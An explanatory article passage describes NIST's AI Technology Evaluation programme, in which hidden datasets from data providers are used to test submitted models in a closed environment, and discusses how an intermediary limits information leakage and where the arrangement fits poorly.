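NIST is launching a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that avoids much of the direct contact. "Data providers" supply a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, while "model providers" submit AI models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. The first three tasks, from quantum science, genomics and public safety, use models that interpret images.

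Data providers learn how well leading models do their task, and model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data, without the two groups having to meet. With three data providers and ten model providers, direct dealings would create 30 relationships in which someone could reveal too much, compared with 13 if everyone deals only with NIST.

NIST still has to handle questions it can't answer alone. If a model provider asks whether an image may contain more than one cell, perhaps only the genomics laboratory will know. NIST can send the laboratory a general version of the question without naming the company, then check the reply for test content before sending it to all the model providers. The announcement does not describe such a procedure, but participants must accept an agreement and rules, which could include one.

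The arrangement suits finished models and existing datasets. It would be harder to use in a programme like In the Moment, where the developers' work partly determines what the test should measure. An intermediary could handle the software and hidden scenarios, but the researchers would still have to meet to decide what counts as alignment.
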